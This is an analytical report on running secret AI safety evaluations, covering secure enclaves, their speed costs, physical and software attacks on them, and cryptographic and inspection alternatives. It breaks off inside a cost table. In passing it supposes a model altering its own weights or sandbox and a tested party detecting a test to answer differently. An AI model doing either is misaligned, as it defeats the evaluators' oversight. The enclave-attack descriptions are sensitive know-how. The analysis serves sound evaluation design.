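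The paper reports no scores, prompt count or slowdown measurements, so it does not show how safe the model was or how well the enclave would handle a large test. Half of its 30 authors are affiliated with Google. The others come from the evaluators, MLCommons and OpenMined, and the first author belongs to both Google and OpenMined. This was a joint engineering project, and nobody in it was assigned to try to break the system.

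### What AVERI still had to trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three weaknesses in the pilot. First, Google ran its model with some proprietary code that nobody could inspect or limit to an approved list, because replacing it would have been too much work. AVERI knew this and accepted it.

The second weakness was in the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the expected measurements, so outsiders can compare an enclave against them. The source code is open and outsiders have validated the build process, but they can't derive the measurements from the code themselves, because building an identical copy requires private signing keys.

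Finally, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore relied partly on the tested company's services to learn which software was running.

These weaknesses matter more because Google, the tested party in the pilot, also supplied the cloud. The usual argument for an enclave is that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to steal the data, which is reassuring if neither has much reason to help the other. But here the cloud company had an obvious interest in the probes. Google would still have had to get around the protections in the Intel and Nvidia chips, though these may be less reliable against someone with physical access. Code that nobody could inspect might have offered an easier route, since a program inside the enclave handles the probes in readable form.

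There is no sign that Google tried anything of the kind. The pilot also protects against accidents, because ordinary logs would no longer collect the probes. But Isaac and colleagues state without qualification in their announcement that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts, which is true only if AVERI was right to trust the software it could not check.

In a test between rival states, the machine should belong to someone other than the tested party, and the institute should verify the attestation itself. Both sides would also need either open code or a strict check on the hidden parts. The 2024 trial used an outside cloud and fully visible code, but it had no secrets to protect. The 2026 pilot involved real secrets, but Google ran the cloud and kept some of the code private.

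### How much speed an enclave costs

Trask and colleagues write that their system has a computing overhead of less than 5%, but they take this figure from a 2023 NVIDIA article. More recent measurements vary widely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads on the same machine with the protection on and off. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a similar comparison on a newer server. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) gives results for a model close in size to GLM-5.2.

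| Measured by | Chips | Model | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | about 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | about 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters, unmodified software | 34–39% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | 1.0–7.5% |
| McCann-Sayles and Verma | 8 H200 | GLM-5.1, about 744 billion parameters | 6.7% |
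| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35–63% |

The largest losses come from small models, because the AI chip itself computes at almost full speed. The delay arises mainly when the processor sends it an instruction through the encrypted channel. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, a difference of about 12. If producing the next token for each request takes $n$ instructions, the added time is roughly

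$$\Delta t \approx n \times 12\ \mu\text{s}$$

A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions per step, which by the formula adds about 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds, so the formula accounts for nearly all of the increase. Each step takes longer for a large model, or one that answers many requests at once, so the same delay is a smaller share of the total time.

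Better software removes most of the delay. The chip can record a sequence of instructions and replay it on a single command. In an artificial test with about 181 instructions per step, replaying instructions this way reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04. With another change, the system can copy out finished tokens while it computes the next ones. With patched software, a 72-billion-parameter model on one chip lost 0% to 6.5% of its speed, depending on the workload.

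When a model runs on several chips, the encrypted traffic between them adds a second source of overhead. It takes up a larger share of the time when answers are short, and Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of about 14% for answers of 256 tokens. Safety tests may well produce answers this short, since a refusal often takes only a few sentences.

Most of the favourable figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the technology. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, McCann-Sayles and Verma wrote for the enclave provider Tinfoil, and Nvidia makes the chips. However, the less favourable results fit the same explanation. Schambach and colleagues tested a small model with short texts, and the overhead fell as they processed more requests together.

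Even a large overhead would hardly matter to the institute. The earlier estimate for GLM-5.2 was a little over an hour and a half to answer 300 probes one at a time. At a third of that speed, the test would take less than five hours. Encryption also slows the loading of the weights. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, it cut the transfer rate from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second, and at the lower rate, loading 753 GB would take about three and a half minutes.

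Enclaves used to be much slower and more expensive for anyone who could not use an AI chip. Schnabl and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud, with the weights compressed to four bits each. Their enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, against 202 on an AI chip without an enclave. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the 300 probes would take almost four days instead of 50 minutes. The enclave cost nearly 50 times as much as the AI chip, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. (Schnabl and colleagues give a factor of 21.7, which matches the price of an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The compressed model also scored lower on MMLU, at 51.4% against 58.9%.

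Model size remains a limit. Nvidia supports confidential computing across up to eight linked chips. Eight B200 chips have about 1,464 GB of usable memory, enough for GLM-5.2 but not for Kimi K3, which needs 2,800 GB at one byte per parameter. Models too large for eight chips need several protected servers that exchange encrypted data. Trask and colleagues list this as future work, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure it. The 2024 trial team also warned that the timing of traffic between many chips could reveal information about the model.

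### Legal agreements and code review

In the 2024 trial, the human steps took far longer than the automated ones. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer, the computation and the delivery of the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. The human steps took this long even though everyone was on the same call and the participants were reviewing a simple program for a public model.

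The 2026 pilot had the same bottleneck on a larger scale. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now delay double-blind tests more than hardware speed does. They don't say how long either took. NCC Group's 100 person-days on Private AI Compute may give a rough idea of how much work a serious outside review takes, although 15 of those days went into a public summary.

The two sides could spread this work over many tests by agreeing on one standard enclave, reviewing it thoroughly once, and then reviewing only the changes. Medicine is already moving toward such shared systems. Mitchell (2026), in *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*, reports on a platform that runs medical AI models on patient data inside enclaves without exposing the data or the model's code. For the company in the example, though, a new model design may require new code to run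 it, and every update to the standard software changes the measurement.

Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something as simple as the padlock in a web browser, and the 2026 paper sets the same goal. Such a symbol would suit organisations that broadly trust each other. People rely on the padlock because they trust the browser maker and the firms that issue website certificates. Rival states might have no such trusted intermediary, so their engineers would still have to examine the details behind the symbol.

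### Agents, outside graders and internal activity

A set of questions is about the easiest test to run in an enclave, because only the probes going in and the answers coming out need a connection. A task environment is harder because the model has to use tools and react to the results. UK AISI's simulated company network, for instance, would have to run either inside the enclave or on the institute's own machines.

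If the network runs inside the enclave, the company and the institute must review much more software. An approved list of mathematical functions would be of little use for a whole operating system, so they would depend on a sandbox. If the network runs at the institute, the enclave needs an open channel to it throughout the test. The channel can be encrypted so the company cannot read it, but the company would have to worry about how much information leaves through it, since a single attempt can involve up to 100 million tokens. Open web access would also put the probes at risk.

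Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help with dangerous agents. If a model tried to alter its weights or its sandbox, they write, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. Their own description of attestation gives reason to doubt this. The enclave measures its software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator with remote access could change the code after the report. To catch a model that did the same, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software during the test.

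Grading can also leak the probes. AVERI's staff graded the answers themselves, but many tests use a second AI model as the judge, and AILuminate normally uses several. The judge usually needs to see the question as well as the answer. If the institute sent both to a commercial API, it would reveal the probe to the API's operator after hiding it from the tested party.

The institute can avoid this by running an open-weight judge on its own computers after it receives the answers. If the company will let only a total score leave the enclave, the judge has to run inside it. The judge then takes up memory alongside the tested model, and the company may want to check that it grades fairly. A private judge would also put a third party's secret weights in the enclave, and that party would need to approve the arrangement too.

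Some evaluators also want to study a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between reading a question and answering it. These can reveal problems that don't show in its answers. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested this on GLM-5.1 in an enclave with eight H200 chips, using UK AISI's open-source tool vllm-lens. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, the enclave added 33–38% to the running time in these tests, compared with about 5–7% in ordinary use.

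The tool copies the numbers with small pieces of code that run at each layer of the model. When the chip replays a recorded sequence of instructions, it skips this code, so the tool has to turn the recording off. The processor then sends each instruction separately, and encryption delays each one. In the runs for which McCann-Sayles and Verma give times, turning off the recording without an enclave raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds. Adding the tool and the enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds, almost five times the original. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest turning off the recording only for the layers under study, which would recover some of the speed.

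The amount of data is a bigger problem for the company. Suppose a model has 80 layers and produces 8,000 numbers per layer for each token, at two bytes each. That comes to 1.28 MB per token, or 768 GB for 300 answers of 2,000 tokens, which is slightly more than the size of GLM-5.2's weights. Code that could export that much data could export a copy of the model instead. Pour Demain's design therefore restricts and monitors what leaves the enclave, so an evaluator would have to do most of the analysis inside and take out only the findings.

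## Whether rival states can trust the hardware

With an enclave, a user no longer has to trust most of the people who run a machine, but has to trust the company that made the chip more. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a user of AMD's enclaves has to believe that AMD built no backdoor into the chip, keeps its root keys secret, writes firmware without exploitable flaws and issues genuine certificates. The user also has to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the chip physically. In the cloud, that is usually the company whose software the enclave is meant to shut out.

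A bank can accept this, because the two companies have little reason to collude against it. Two hostile governments have more reason to worry, because every chip maker and data centre is in a country whose government may be able to order it to help.

### Who controls what in a US–China test

Suppose the institute is American, the company is Chinese, and the enclave combines an Intel or AMD processor with Nvidia's AI chips. All three chipmakers are American, so the Chinese company would have to trust that the chips have no hidden function for copying its weights. Inspecting the chips would not rule out such a function. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on checking compliance with AI agreements between rival states, advises each side to distrust any chip it did not make itself, even after inspecting it.

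The signing keys also give the Americans an advantage. Anyone with a processor's signing key can produce a valid attestation for an unprotected machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root keys of every processor they ship, though the engineer calls this speculative. The post adds that the US government can demand information through national security letters, which forbid the recipient to tell its customers. The government issued more than 11,000 of these letters in 2023. If it obtained the keys, it could send the Chinese company a valid attestation from a fake enclave and receive the weights.

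Each side can check the attestation on its own computer, but it needs the makers' certificates and lists of revoked keys, which also come from American companies. China can have an advantage only through physical possession of the machine, which depends on where the machine is located.

| | Machine in China | Machine in the US | Machine in a third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | US | US | US |
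| Signing keys | US | US | US |
| Certificates and revocation lists | US | US | US |
| Physical possession | China | US | Whichever side has more influence there |

With the machine in the US, every row favours the Americans, and the Chinese company's weights would be about as safe if it gave them to the institute on a disk. With the machine in China, the institute should not accept the arrangement, because the company's side can attack the hardware to get at the 300 probes. The company could perhaps accept it, because even if the Americans knew of a weakness in the chip, they would still need a way to get the weights out of a building they do not control.

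Suppose a Chinese institute tests an American company's model. If the machine is in the US, the Americans control everything and the Chinese probes are at risk, while a machine in China puts the American weights at risk. If China supplied the chips, the first three rows would favour China, and the Americans would have the same objections.

### Attacks on enclaves since 2025

In September and October 2025, university researchers published three attacks on enclaves in current use. All three required physical access to the server but only cheap equipment. A fourth attack, published in 2026, used only software.

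| Attack | What it exposed | Reported equipment cost | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | A signing key for Intel's SGX enclaves, which protect single programs | Under $1,000 | Out of scope (Intel) |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | Protected data on Intel and AMD servers | Under €50 | Out of scope (Intel) |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Signing keys of fully updated Intel processors, and a key inside an AMD enclave | Under $1,000 | Out of scope (Intel and AMD) |
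| BadFuse (2026) | The root secret of AMD's first chips with SEV-SNP, its current type of enclave | None, software only | No action necessary (AMD) |

"Out of scope" means that the maker never promised protection against attacks of this kind.

TEE.fail matters most for double-blind tests, because it affects the type of Intel enclave that protects whole virtual machines and works with Nvidia's AI chips. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used an extracted key to sign false attestations. They could also pass Nvidia's attestation check while running the work on an AI chip with no protection. A tested party that did the same could read all the institute's probes and still give the institute a valid report. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts and consider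 the attack within reach of hobbyists.

Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. According to KU Leuven's announcement, an attacker with access to the server's motherboard can carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The announcement gives data centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how someone might get that access.

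Manufacturers cannot repair the processors already in use. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence for enclave users, traces both TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, and notes that a fix requires hardware changes. Intel has indicated that a software update cannot make those changes, and its security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeated that such attacks are out of scope. Asad and colleagues side with the manufacturers, arguing that the attacks confirm physical security was always the host's job. They add that AMD has begun to narrow the gap in protection with a start-up check against an earlier, related attack.

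For ordinary customers, this is a fair defence. Large cloud companies have armed guards, and an attacker would need help from several people, any of whom might reveal the attack. In a test between rival states, however, the tested party employs the guards at its own data centre.

The hardware is vulnerable to software attacks as well as to whoever possesses it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret from which AMD's older chips derive their signing keys. AMD designed these keys so that a chip running old, flawed firmware could not pass for an updated one. With this secret, an attacker can sign a report for any firmware version, including the newest. AMD replied that no action was needed, because the attack depends on an earlier flaw it had already disclosed.

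An institute can protect itself from this attack by refusing reports from that generation of chips, but it can't screen out chips with flaws that nobody has published. Shen and Qin, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned AMD before publishing, as the American and Belgian groups warned the makers. A government agency that found a similar flaw would have good reason to keep it secret.

Many enclave users have responded by checking where a machine is. An attestation identifies the processor and the software, but it doesn't usually show who has the machine. Intel has designed an additional statement that the operator signs to confirm which processors it holds, and a project called Proof of Cloud sends witnesses to check. Chuang and colleagues also describe lists of approved processors in secure buildings. These measures can expose a server in an attacker's basement, but they don't help the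 American institute if they correctly show that the machine is in a Chinese data centre.

### What has changed since 2024

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered how the US and China might test each other's models. They set three requirements: both sides must know that the test uses the right model, both must keep their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to. They judged the first two "nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations", using enclaves and hash comparisons. But they doubted that existing hardware could withstand a determined state and thought the science of testing still needed substantial work.

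One of Scher and Thiergart's practical objections no longer applies. When they wrote, Nvidia's enclaves worked with only one AI chip at a time, which ruled out most large models. Asad and Grunseid have since run a model on eight protected chips with a slowdown of about 3%. The 2026 pilot with Google also used real secrets from both sides, which nobody had done when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

Their doubts about the hardware are now better supported. They warned that AI chips had not faced enough real-world attacks to justify confidence in them, and that if any flaws proved irreparable, a solution could take several years. The physical attacks of 2025 exposed such a flaw in the processors that work alongside the AI chips. Asad and Grunseid's work does not resolve these doubts, because they measured only speed and assumed the hardware was secure.

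Progress has therefore been much greater for companies than for states. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that AI companies and national institutes could already use enclaves at scale for commercial models. But Harack adds that the makers did not design the technology to withstand great powers, and that if the US or China tried hard to break it, "it might be foolhardy to bet against them". This seems right to me for the Chinese or American data centre in the example, though arrangements that limit what either side can do to the machine might still work.

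### Enclosures that destroy their own keys

One proposal is hardware that reacts to tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed enclosure that contains an AI chip, its memory and a second processor. The second processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It encrypts data, signs statements about what the chip has done and can enforce agreed rules. If a sensor detects someone opening the enclosure, the device erases its secrets, including the signing key. It could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses on it.

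The proposed device addresses the cheap attacks of 2025. In today's servers, the memory is outside the processor, where an attacker can reach it. To reach it in the proposed device, an attacker would first have to break into the enclosure without setting off the sensors. Rival states could also check more of the device than they can of a commercial chip, since the design would be open and all parties would monitor the supply chain.

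The software would still need updates, perhaps every three months. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states could jointly control the device's rules. The states would also have to control security updates jointly, because a state that could install an update alone could use it to copy the probes.

Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of such a device could be designed and tested in less than two years, then fitted to existing chips. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but concede that early ones may have to compromise on security. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* judges that full protection against a highly capable attacker is unlikely in the near future, if it is possible at all. One reason is that a state can practise on its own copies in secret and attack the real device only once its method works every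 time.

An open design does not prove that a finished chip matches it, either. Someone in the factory could add a hidden circuit, and according to the draft, proving that an advanced chip has no such addition is an unsolved problem. The enclosure would make tampering much harder than it is today, but the two states would still need to watch the machine.

### Machines that both sides inspect

Arms-control inspectors face a similar problem with nuclear warheads. An inspector can confirm that an object is a warhead by measuring its radiation, but the full measurement could reveal the warhead's design. The measuring device therefore has to show only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The inspector must be satisfied that the owner has not rigged the device to show green for a dummy, and the owner must be satisfied that it stores and transmits nothing beyond that result. Because both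 sides have to trust the device, neither can simply bring its own.

When a machine is used to test AI models, the inspector has secrets to protect as well as the company. Both the institute and the company must be sure that the machine gives honest results. The institute must also be sure that the machine does not leak the institute's probes, and the company must be sure that it does not leak the company's weights.

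The draft proposes avoiding any chip that both sides have to trust. Each side relies on its own chips only to protect its own interests, and the two sides jointly inspect simpler things such as cables, walls and sensors. For the 300 probes, the two sides could use the guarded room described earlier, with a server that the institute brings. Both sides would also post guards and install sensors for radio signals and sound, and the results would pass through a simple device, built by the company, that lets out only what the two sides have agreed, such as 300 passes or fails.

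The device lets the company control what leaves the room. The institute doesn't have to trust the device with the probes, since the device receives only the results. If the device altered the results, the institute could notice by comparing them with its own record before leaving. The company doesn't have to trust the institute's server, but it does have to trust the room a great deal, because a single hidden transmitter could send out the weights.

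The two sides can also repeat the test on several machines with chips from different countries. This makes a false result much less likely, because a dishonest machine would have to produce the same false answer as all the others. Unfortunately, it makes a leak more likely, because every machine needs a copy of the secrets. Suppose that each of $n$ machines is compromised with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

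$$P(\text{all compromised}) = p^n, \qquad P(\text{at least one compromised}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each of three machines has an independent chance $p = 10\%$ of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised, leaving none to expose a false result, is 0.1%. The chance that at least one is compromised and could leak secrets is 27%. Extra machines therefore help check the score, but the walls and guards have to protect the secrets.

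Random selection could help when one side might have altered the machines after purchase. The two governments could buy ten identical servers, draw lots to choose one for the test, and take the other nine apart. If one side had tampered with a single server, it would have a one in ten chance of getting that server into the test, and otherwise the other side would find it among the nine. If it had tampered with two or more, at least one would always be among those taken apart.

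This works only if the search can find the tampering. A search would probably reveal a radio transmitter, but it might not reveal a change to a few of the billions of transistors in a chip. The method also gives no protection if every chip of that model has the same hidden flaw.

### Catching a cheat who wants to stay hidden

Perfect hardware may not be necessary if a state would suffer badly from being caught. The draft uses a model from cryptography in which an attacker will cheat only if it can remain undetected. Cheating does not pay when

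$$d \times C > G$$

where $d$ is the chance of detection, $C$ is the cost of being caught and $G$ is the expected gain. If being caught would cost twenty times what the state could gain, a detection rate of just over 5% would be enough to deter it.

This reasoning works better for false results than for stolen secrets. Another machine can expose a false result by repeating the calculation and getting a different answer. Copying 300 probes leaves the answers unchanged, so $d$ may be close to zero. The weights of a leading model may also be so valuable that $G$ exceeds any realistic penalty.

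A mismatch between two machines does not prove that anyone cheated, since a software bug or a stray particle that flipped a bit in memory could also cause it. Treating every mismatch as cheating would soon make the agreement collapse, but excusing them all would let a cheat always claim a fault. The draft recommends extensive testing beforehand to learn what accidental errors look like, followed by an agreed procedure for investigating any other mismatches.

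### A data centre that both sides trust

The two states could make the shared room permanent. In Harack's version, both sides oversee a "secure neutral data centre". The company's ordinary machines produce cryptographic commitments to the computations they run. The company later brings the underlying data to the neutral centre, where the commitments show whether it is the right data. Approved software then checks the computations without revealing them to the other side.

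The same building could host tests with secret probes. Scher and Thiergart warn that a trusted building does not by itself show that the company has brought the correct model, so a weight commitment would be essential. They suggest that the building would suit ambitious tests better than an enclave, because evaluators may want to train the model further or study its internal activity, and it is hard to specify all the code they will need in advance.

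Two governments could begin with one room and a few servers rather than a full data centre, since a single server with eight H200 chips can hold GLM-5.2. A facility for monitoring all of a country's AI work would have to be much larger. At either size, the main difficulty is that both sides have to agree on the builders, the guards, the electricity supply and everyone who enters. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and recommend starting early.

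An enclave would be more useful inside such a building than outside it. The attacks of 2025 need physical access, which guards from both sides could prevent. A forged attestation would also be less useful to the forger, because the company's staff could see which machine was about to receive the weights. Without a network connection, a hidden function in the chip could not easily send anything out. The enclave would also protect the secrets from a technician who got past the guards for a few minutes.

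The machine could still leak secrets through the approved results, and one side could still bribe or threaten a guard. The two sides can reduce the first risk by limiting the results to a few hundred bits. They can reduce the second by using teams of guards from different countries, but I know of no way to remove it.

### Computing on encrypted probes

Cryptography could let the two sides run the test without trusting a chip or a building. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) distinguishes several methods by who does the computing and who learns the result. Two of them could keep both the probes and the weights secret.

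In homomorphic encryption, the institute encrypts a probe $x$ and sends it to the company. The company runs its model on the encrypted probe and returns an encrypted answer, which only the institute can decrypt:

$$\mathrm{Dec}\big(\mathrm{Eval}(f_W, \mathrm{Enc}(x))\big) = f_W(x)$$

Here $f_W$ is the model with weights $W$, $\mathrm{Enc}$ and $\mathrm{Dec}$ are encryption and decryption, and $\mathrm{Eval}$ is the computation on encrypted data. The company sees neither the probe nor the answer, and the institute sees the answer without seeing the weights.

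In secure multi-party computation, the two sides compute together on secret numbers that each has split into random-looking pieces called shares. Suppose the institute wants to hide the number 7, using arithmetic that keeps only the last two digits. It picks a random number, 52, keeps that as its own share, and gives the company 55. The shares add up to 107, whose last two digits are 07, but the company can't work out the 7 from 55 alone. The company splits its weights in the same way. The two sides can add hidden numbers by each adding its own shares, but they have to exchange messages to multiply them. At the end, they combine their shares of the result and reveal only what they agreed to reveal.

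Language models do so many multiplications that these exchanges are slow. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) compared the speed of three methods on machines with H100 chips, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and samples of 100 tokens.

| Method | Time per sample | Time for 5,153 samples | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted third party, no encryption during computation | 0.053 seconds | under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
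| Secure enclave | 0.054 seconds | under 5 minutes | 26 GB |
| Secure multi-party computation | 12.27 seconds | about 17.6 hours | 199,000 GB |

The cryptographic method was about 230 times slower than ordinary computation and exchanged about 39 GB of data per sample, while the enclave added almost no delay. Rajore and colleagues connected their machines at 24 gigabits per second. Two rival states with a one-gigabit-per-second link would need over five minutes just to transfer the data for one sample, or about a day for 300 short questions.

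Long answers take much longer, because the model has to run again for every new token. Duddu and He report in their review of more recent work that private inference with cryptography has overheads of "hundreds of seconds per token". They are proposing an enclave-based alternative, so they have some interest in stressing the cost, but the figure rules out many tests even if it is several times too high. At 100 seconds per token, 300 answers of 2,000 tokens would take

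$$300 \times 2{,}000 \times 100 = 60{,}000{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 1.9 years, compared with a little over an hour and a half for GLM-5.2 without encryption. If each answer were a single token, such as A, B, C or D, the same calculation would give about 8 hours. A small multiple-choice test may therefore be practical, while a long task in a simulated network is far out of reach.

The largest models could be slower still. GLM-5.2 usually uses only 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters for each token, and if the company could see which ones a probe needed, it would learn something about the probe. To hide this, the two sides might have to compute with all 753 billion for each token.

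Rival states face other obstacles besides speed. Rajore and colleagues note that secure multi-party computation requires both sides to know the model's architecture, which the company may want to hide. The fastest systems also protect only against a party that follows the procedure but tries to learn what it can from the messages. Rival states would need a version that also protects against cheating. Such versions exist but are less efficient.

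With homomorphic encryption, the company could also run the wrong model. It could not pick out the dangerous questions, but it would know the whole session was a test because ordinary customers do not send encrypted requests. It could then use a more cautious model throughout. The institute would need proof that the answers came from the committed weights.

### Why zero-knowledge proofs do not hide the probes

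A zero-knowledge proof can supply that missing link. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. After answering a probe $x$ with an answer $y$, the company could prove that

$$\text{there are } W \text{ and } r \text{ such that } c = H(W, r) \text{ and } y = f_W(x)$$

where $c$ is the weight commitment that the company made before the test, and $r$ is its random number. The institute learns that the committed model produced the answer, but learns nothing else about the weights. If the model chooses its words partly at random, the two sides also have to agree on how to generate the random numbers. With such a proof, the company could no longer commit to one model and answer with another, and the institute would not need an inspector to look at the weights.

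The party that knows the secret has to create the proof. Here that is the company, which needs the probe in readable form to calculate $f_W(x)$. The company therefore learns every probe in full, since "zero knowledge" refers only to what the institute learns about the weights.

Zero-knowledge proofs suit the problem that most proposals set out to solve. In the general pattern Harack describes, one party runs agreed code on its own private data and convinces another that the result is correct. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* presents the proofs as a possible later replacement for the sealed room, if they become practical. A company would use them in this way to show that its recorded computations followed the rules. Nothing has to be hidden from the company, because it already has those records.

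In principle, the company could compute on encrypted probes and also prove that it used the committed weights. This would protect both sides' secrets and prevent the company from swapping in other weights, but generating the proof would add time to a computation that is already too slow for long answers. A zero-knowledge proof on its own would be useful mainly for probes that the institute is willing to reveal to the company.

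## Using each probe only once

A verifier can safely reveal a probe that it will never use again. Suppose the company commits to its model's weights on Monday and receives the 300 probes on Tuesday. It may copy them all, but it cannot train the committed model on them because the weights are already fixed. It can train its next model on them, but by then the institute will have discarded them and drawn 300 others.

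This method works over an ordinary API, without special hardware or a copy of the weights, but it requires a steady supply of new probes. The company can still recognise a test in progress and answer differently, and it can study the discarded probes to learn which topics, formats and disguises the institute prefers.

### From the sealed reserve to retirement

1. Build a reserve. The institute writes many more probes than one test needs, sorts them by category and keeps them on computers with no internet connection. It does not show them to any AI model that someone else operates, even to translate them or check the spelling. Suppliers can leak probes too. According to Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, MLCommons forbids the firms that write its prompts to license them to several customers.

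2. Seal it. Before the test, the institute gives the company a hash of the whole reserve, mixed with a secret random number. An inspector can later use the hash to confirm that the institute did not add harsher probes for this particular model. The company hands over its weight commitment at the same time.

3. Draw the probes at random. Each side supplies a random number, both reveal their numbers at the same moment, and the sum decides which probes the institute uses. Neither side can then steer the draw.

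4. Run them once, in one short window. The institute should still ask each probe several times during that window, because a model's answers vary. *The Instability of Safety* compared single answers from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single answer gave the wrong verdict for about 7.5% of prompts, and that three answers reduced this to about 5%. The repeats leak nothing extra, since the company already has the probe. If the connection fails after 40 probes, those 40 are spent.

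5. Retire them. The institute moves the spent probes out of the reserve and never scores that company on them again.

6. Publish them, if that is safe. Once the result is final, the institute can release the probes, though it would show questions about weapons only to the company.

### How many probes a test needs

Suppose the model gives dangerous help in a fraction $p$ of the relevant situations, and the institute draws its probes independently from those situations. One probe misses the fault with probability $1-p$, and $n$ probes all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation, the institute needs

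$$1-(1-p)^n \geq 0.95 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

When $p$ is small, this is roughly $3/p$. The institute may also want to test for hazards other than biological weapons. AILuminate covers 12 categories of hazard, and an agreement might require four tests a year.

| True rate of violations | Probes for one category | Probes for 12 categories, four times a year |
|---|---|---|
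| 5% | 59 | 2,832 |
| 1% | 299 | 14,352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 143,760 |

The 300 probes in the example are therefore just enough to catch a fault that appears 1% of the time in one category. If the institute spread them over 12 categories, it would have 25 for each and could reliably catch only faults that appear at least 11% of the time. If it finds no violations in 300 probes, it can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, not that it is zero.

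These numbers depend on the probes being independent. Test authors often write ten versions of one idea, and a model that handles one version well will probably handle the others. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, corrects for this with a standard formula from survey research:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of probes in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. If the institute wrote its 300 probes as 30 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much evidence as 158 independent probes. Kaur describes the formula as an approximation, but any positive correlation makes a clean result less convincing.

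Collecting several answers to the same prompt does not add independent probes either. Kaur cites Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a worse answer than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic collected five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of them were bad. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts produce bad answers, but not how often a user would get one.

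It is harder to know whether the probes come from the relevant situations at all. Kaur compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real requests to chatbots and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. Most of the real requests were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attempts at misuse. If a model gives dangerous help only in long conversations, even 14,352 questions asked one at a time will not reveal it.

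For very rare faults, a skilled attacker may be more useful than a long list of questions. In an illustration by Kaur, an expert session succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the expert fails in one session, that is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts with no violations would provide in distinguishing a violation rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1%. Each question in a session depends on the previous answer, so the whole session counts as one trial. The institute would have to measure the success rates on models it already understood, and every session would also show the company how the institute's experts work.

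### What the probes cost

Written questions are fairly cheap. I assume a specialist paid $150 an hour takes half an hour to write and check each one. At that rate, 14,352 questions a year would cost about $1.1 million and require four people working full time.

Agent tasks, which require the model to operate software or carry out a long project, cost far more. Barber and Denain collected prices from people who build or buy such tasks for training AI models. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a few cost as much as $20,000. One interviewee put the cost of a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. The institute would have to pay for exclusivity because the suppliers' other customers include the developers it wants to test.

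METR offered outside authors $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, but has since paused the programme. *Bounty*, a call for agent tasks, asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and sometimes more than 20. At METR's rate, a six-hour task would cost $1,800, a 20-hour task would cost $6,000, and two weeks of expert work would cost $24,000.

| Kind of probe | Cost of one | Cost of 299 | Cost of 14,352 |
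|---|---|---|---|
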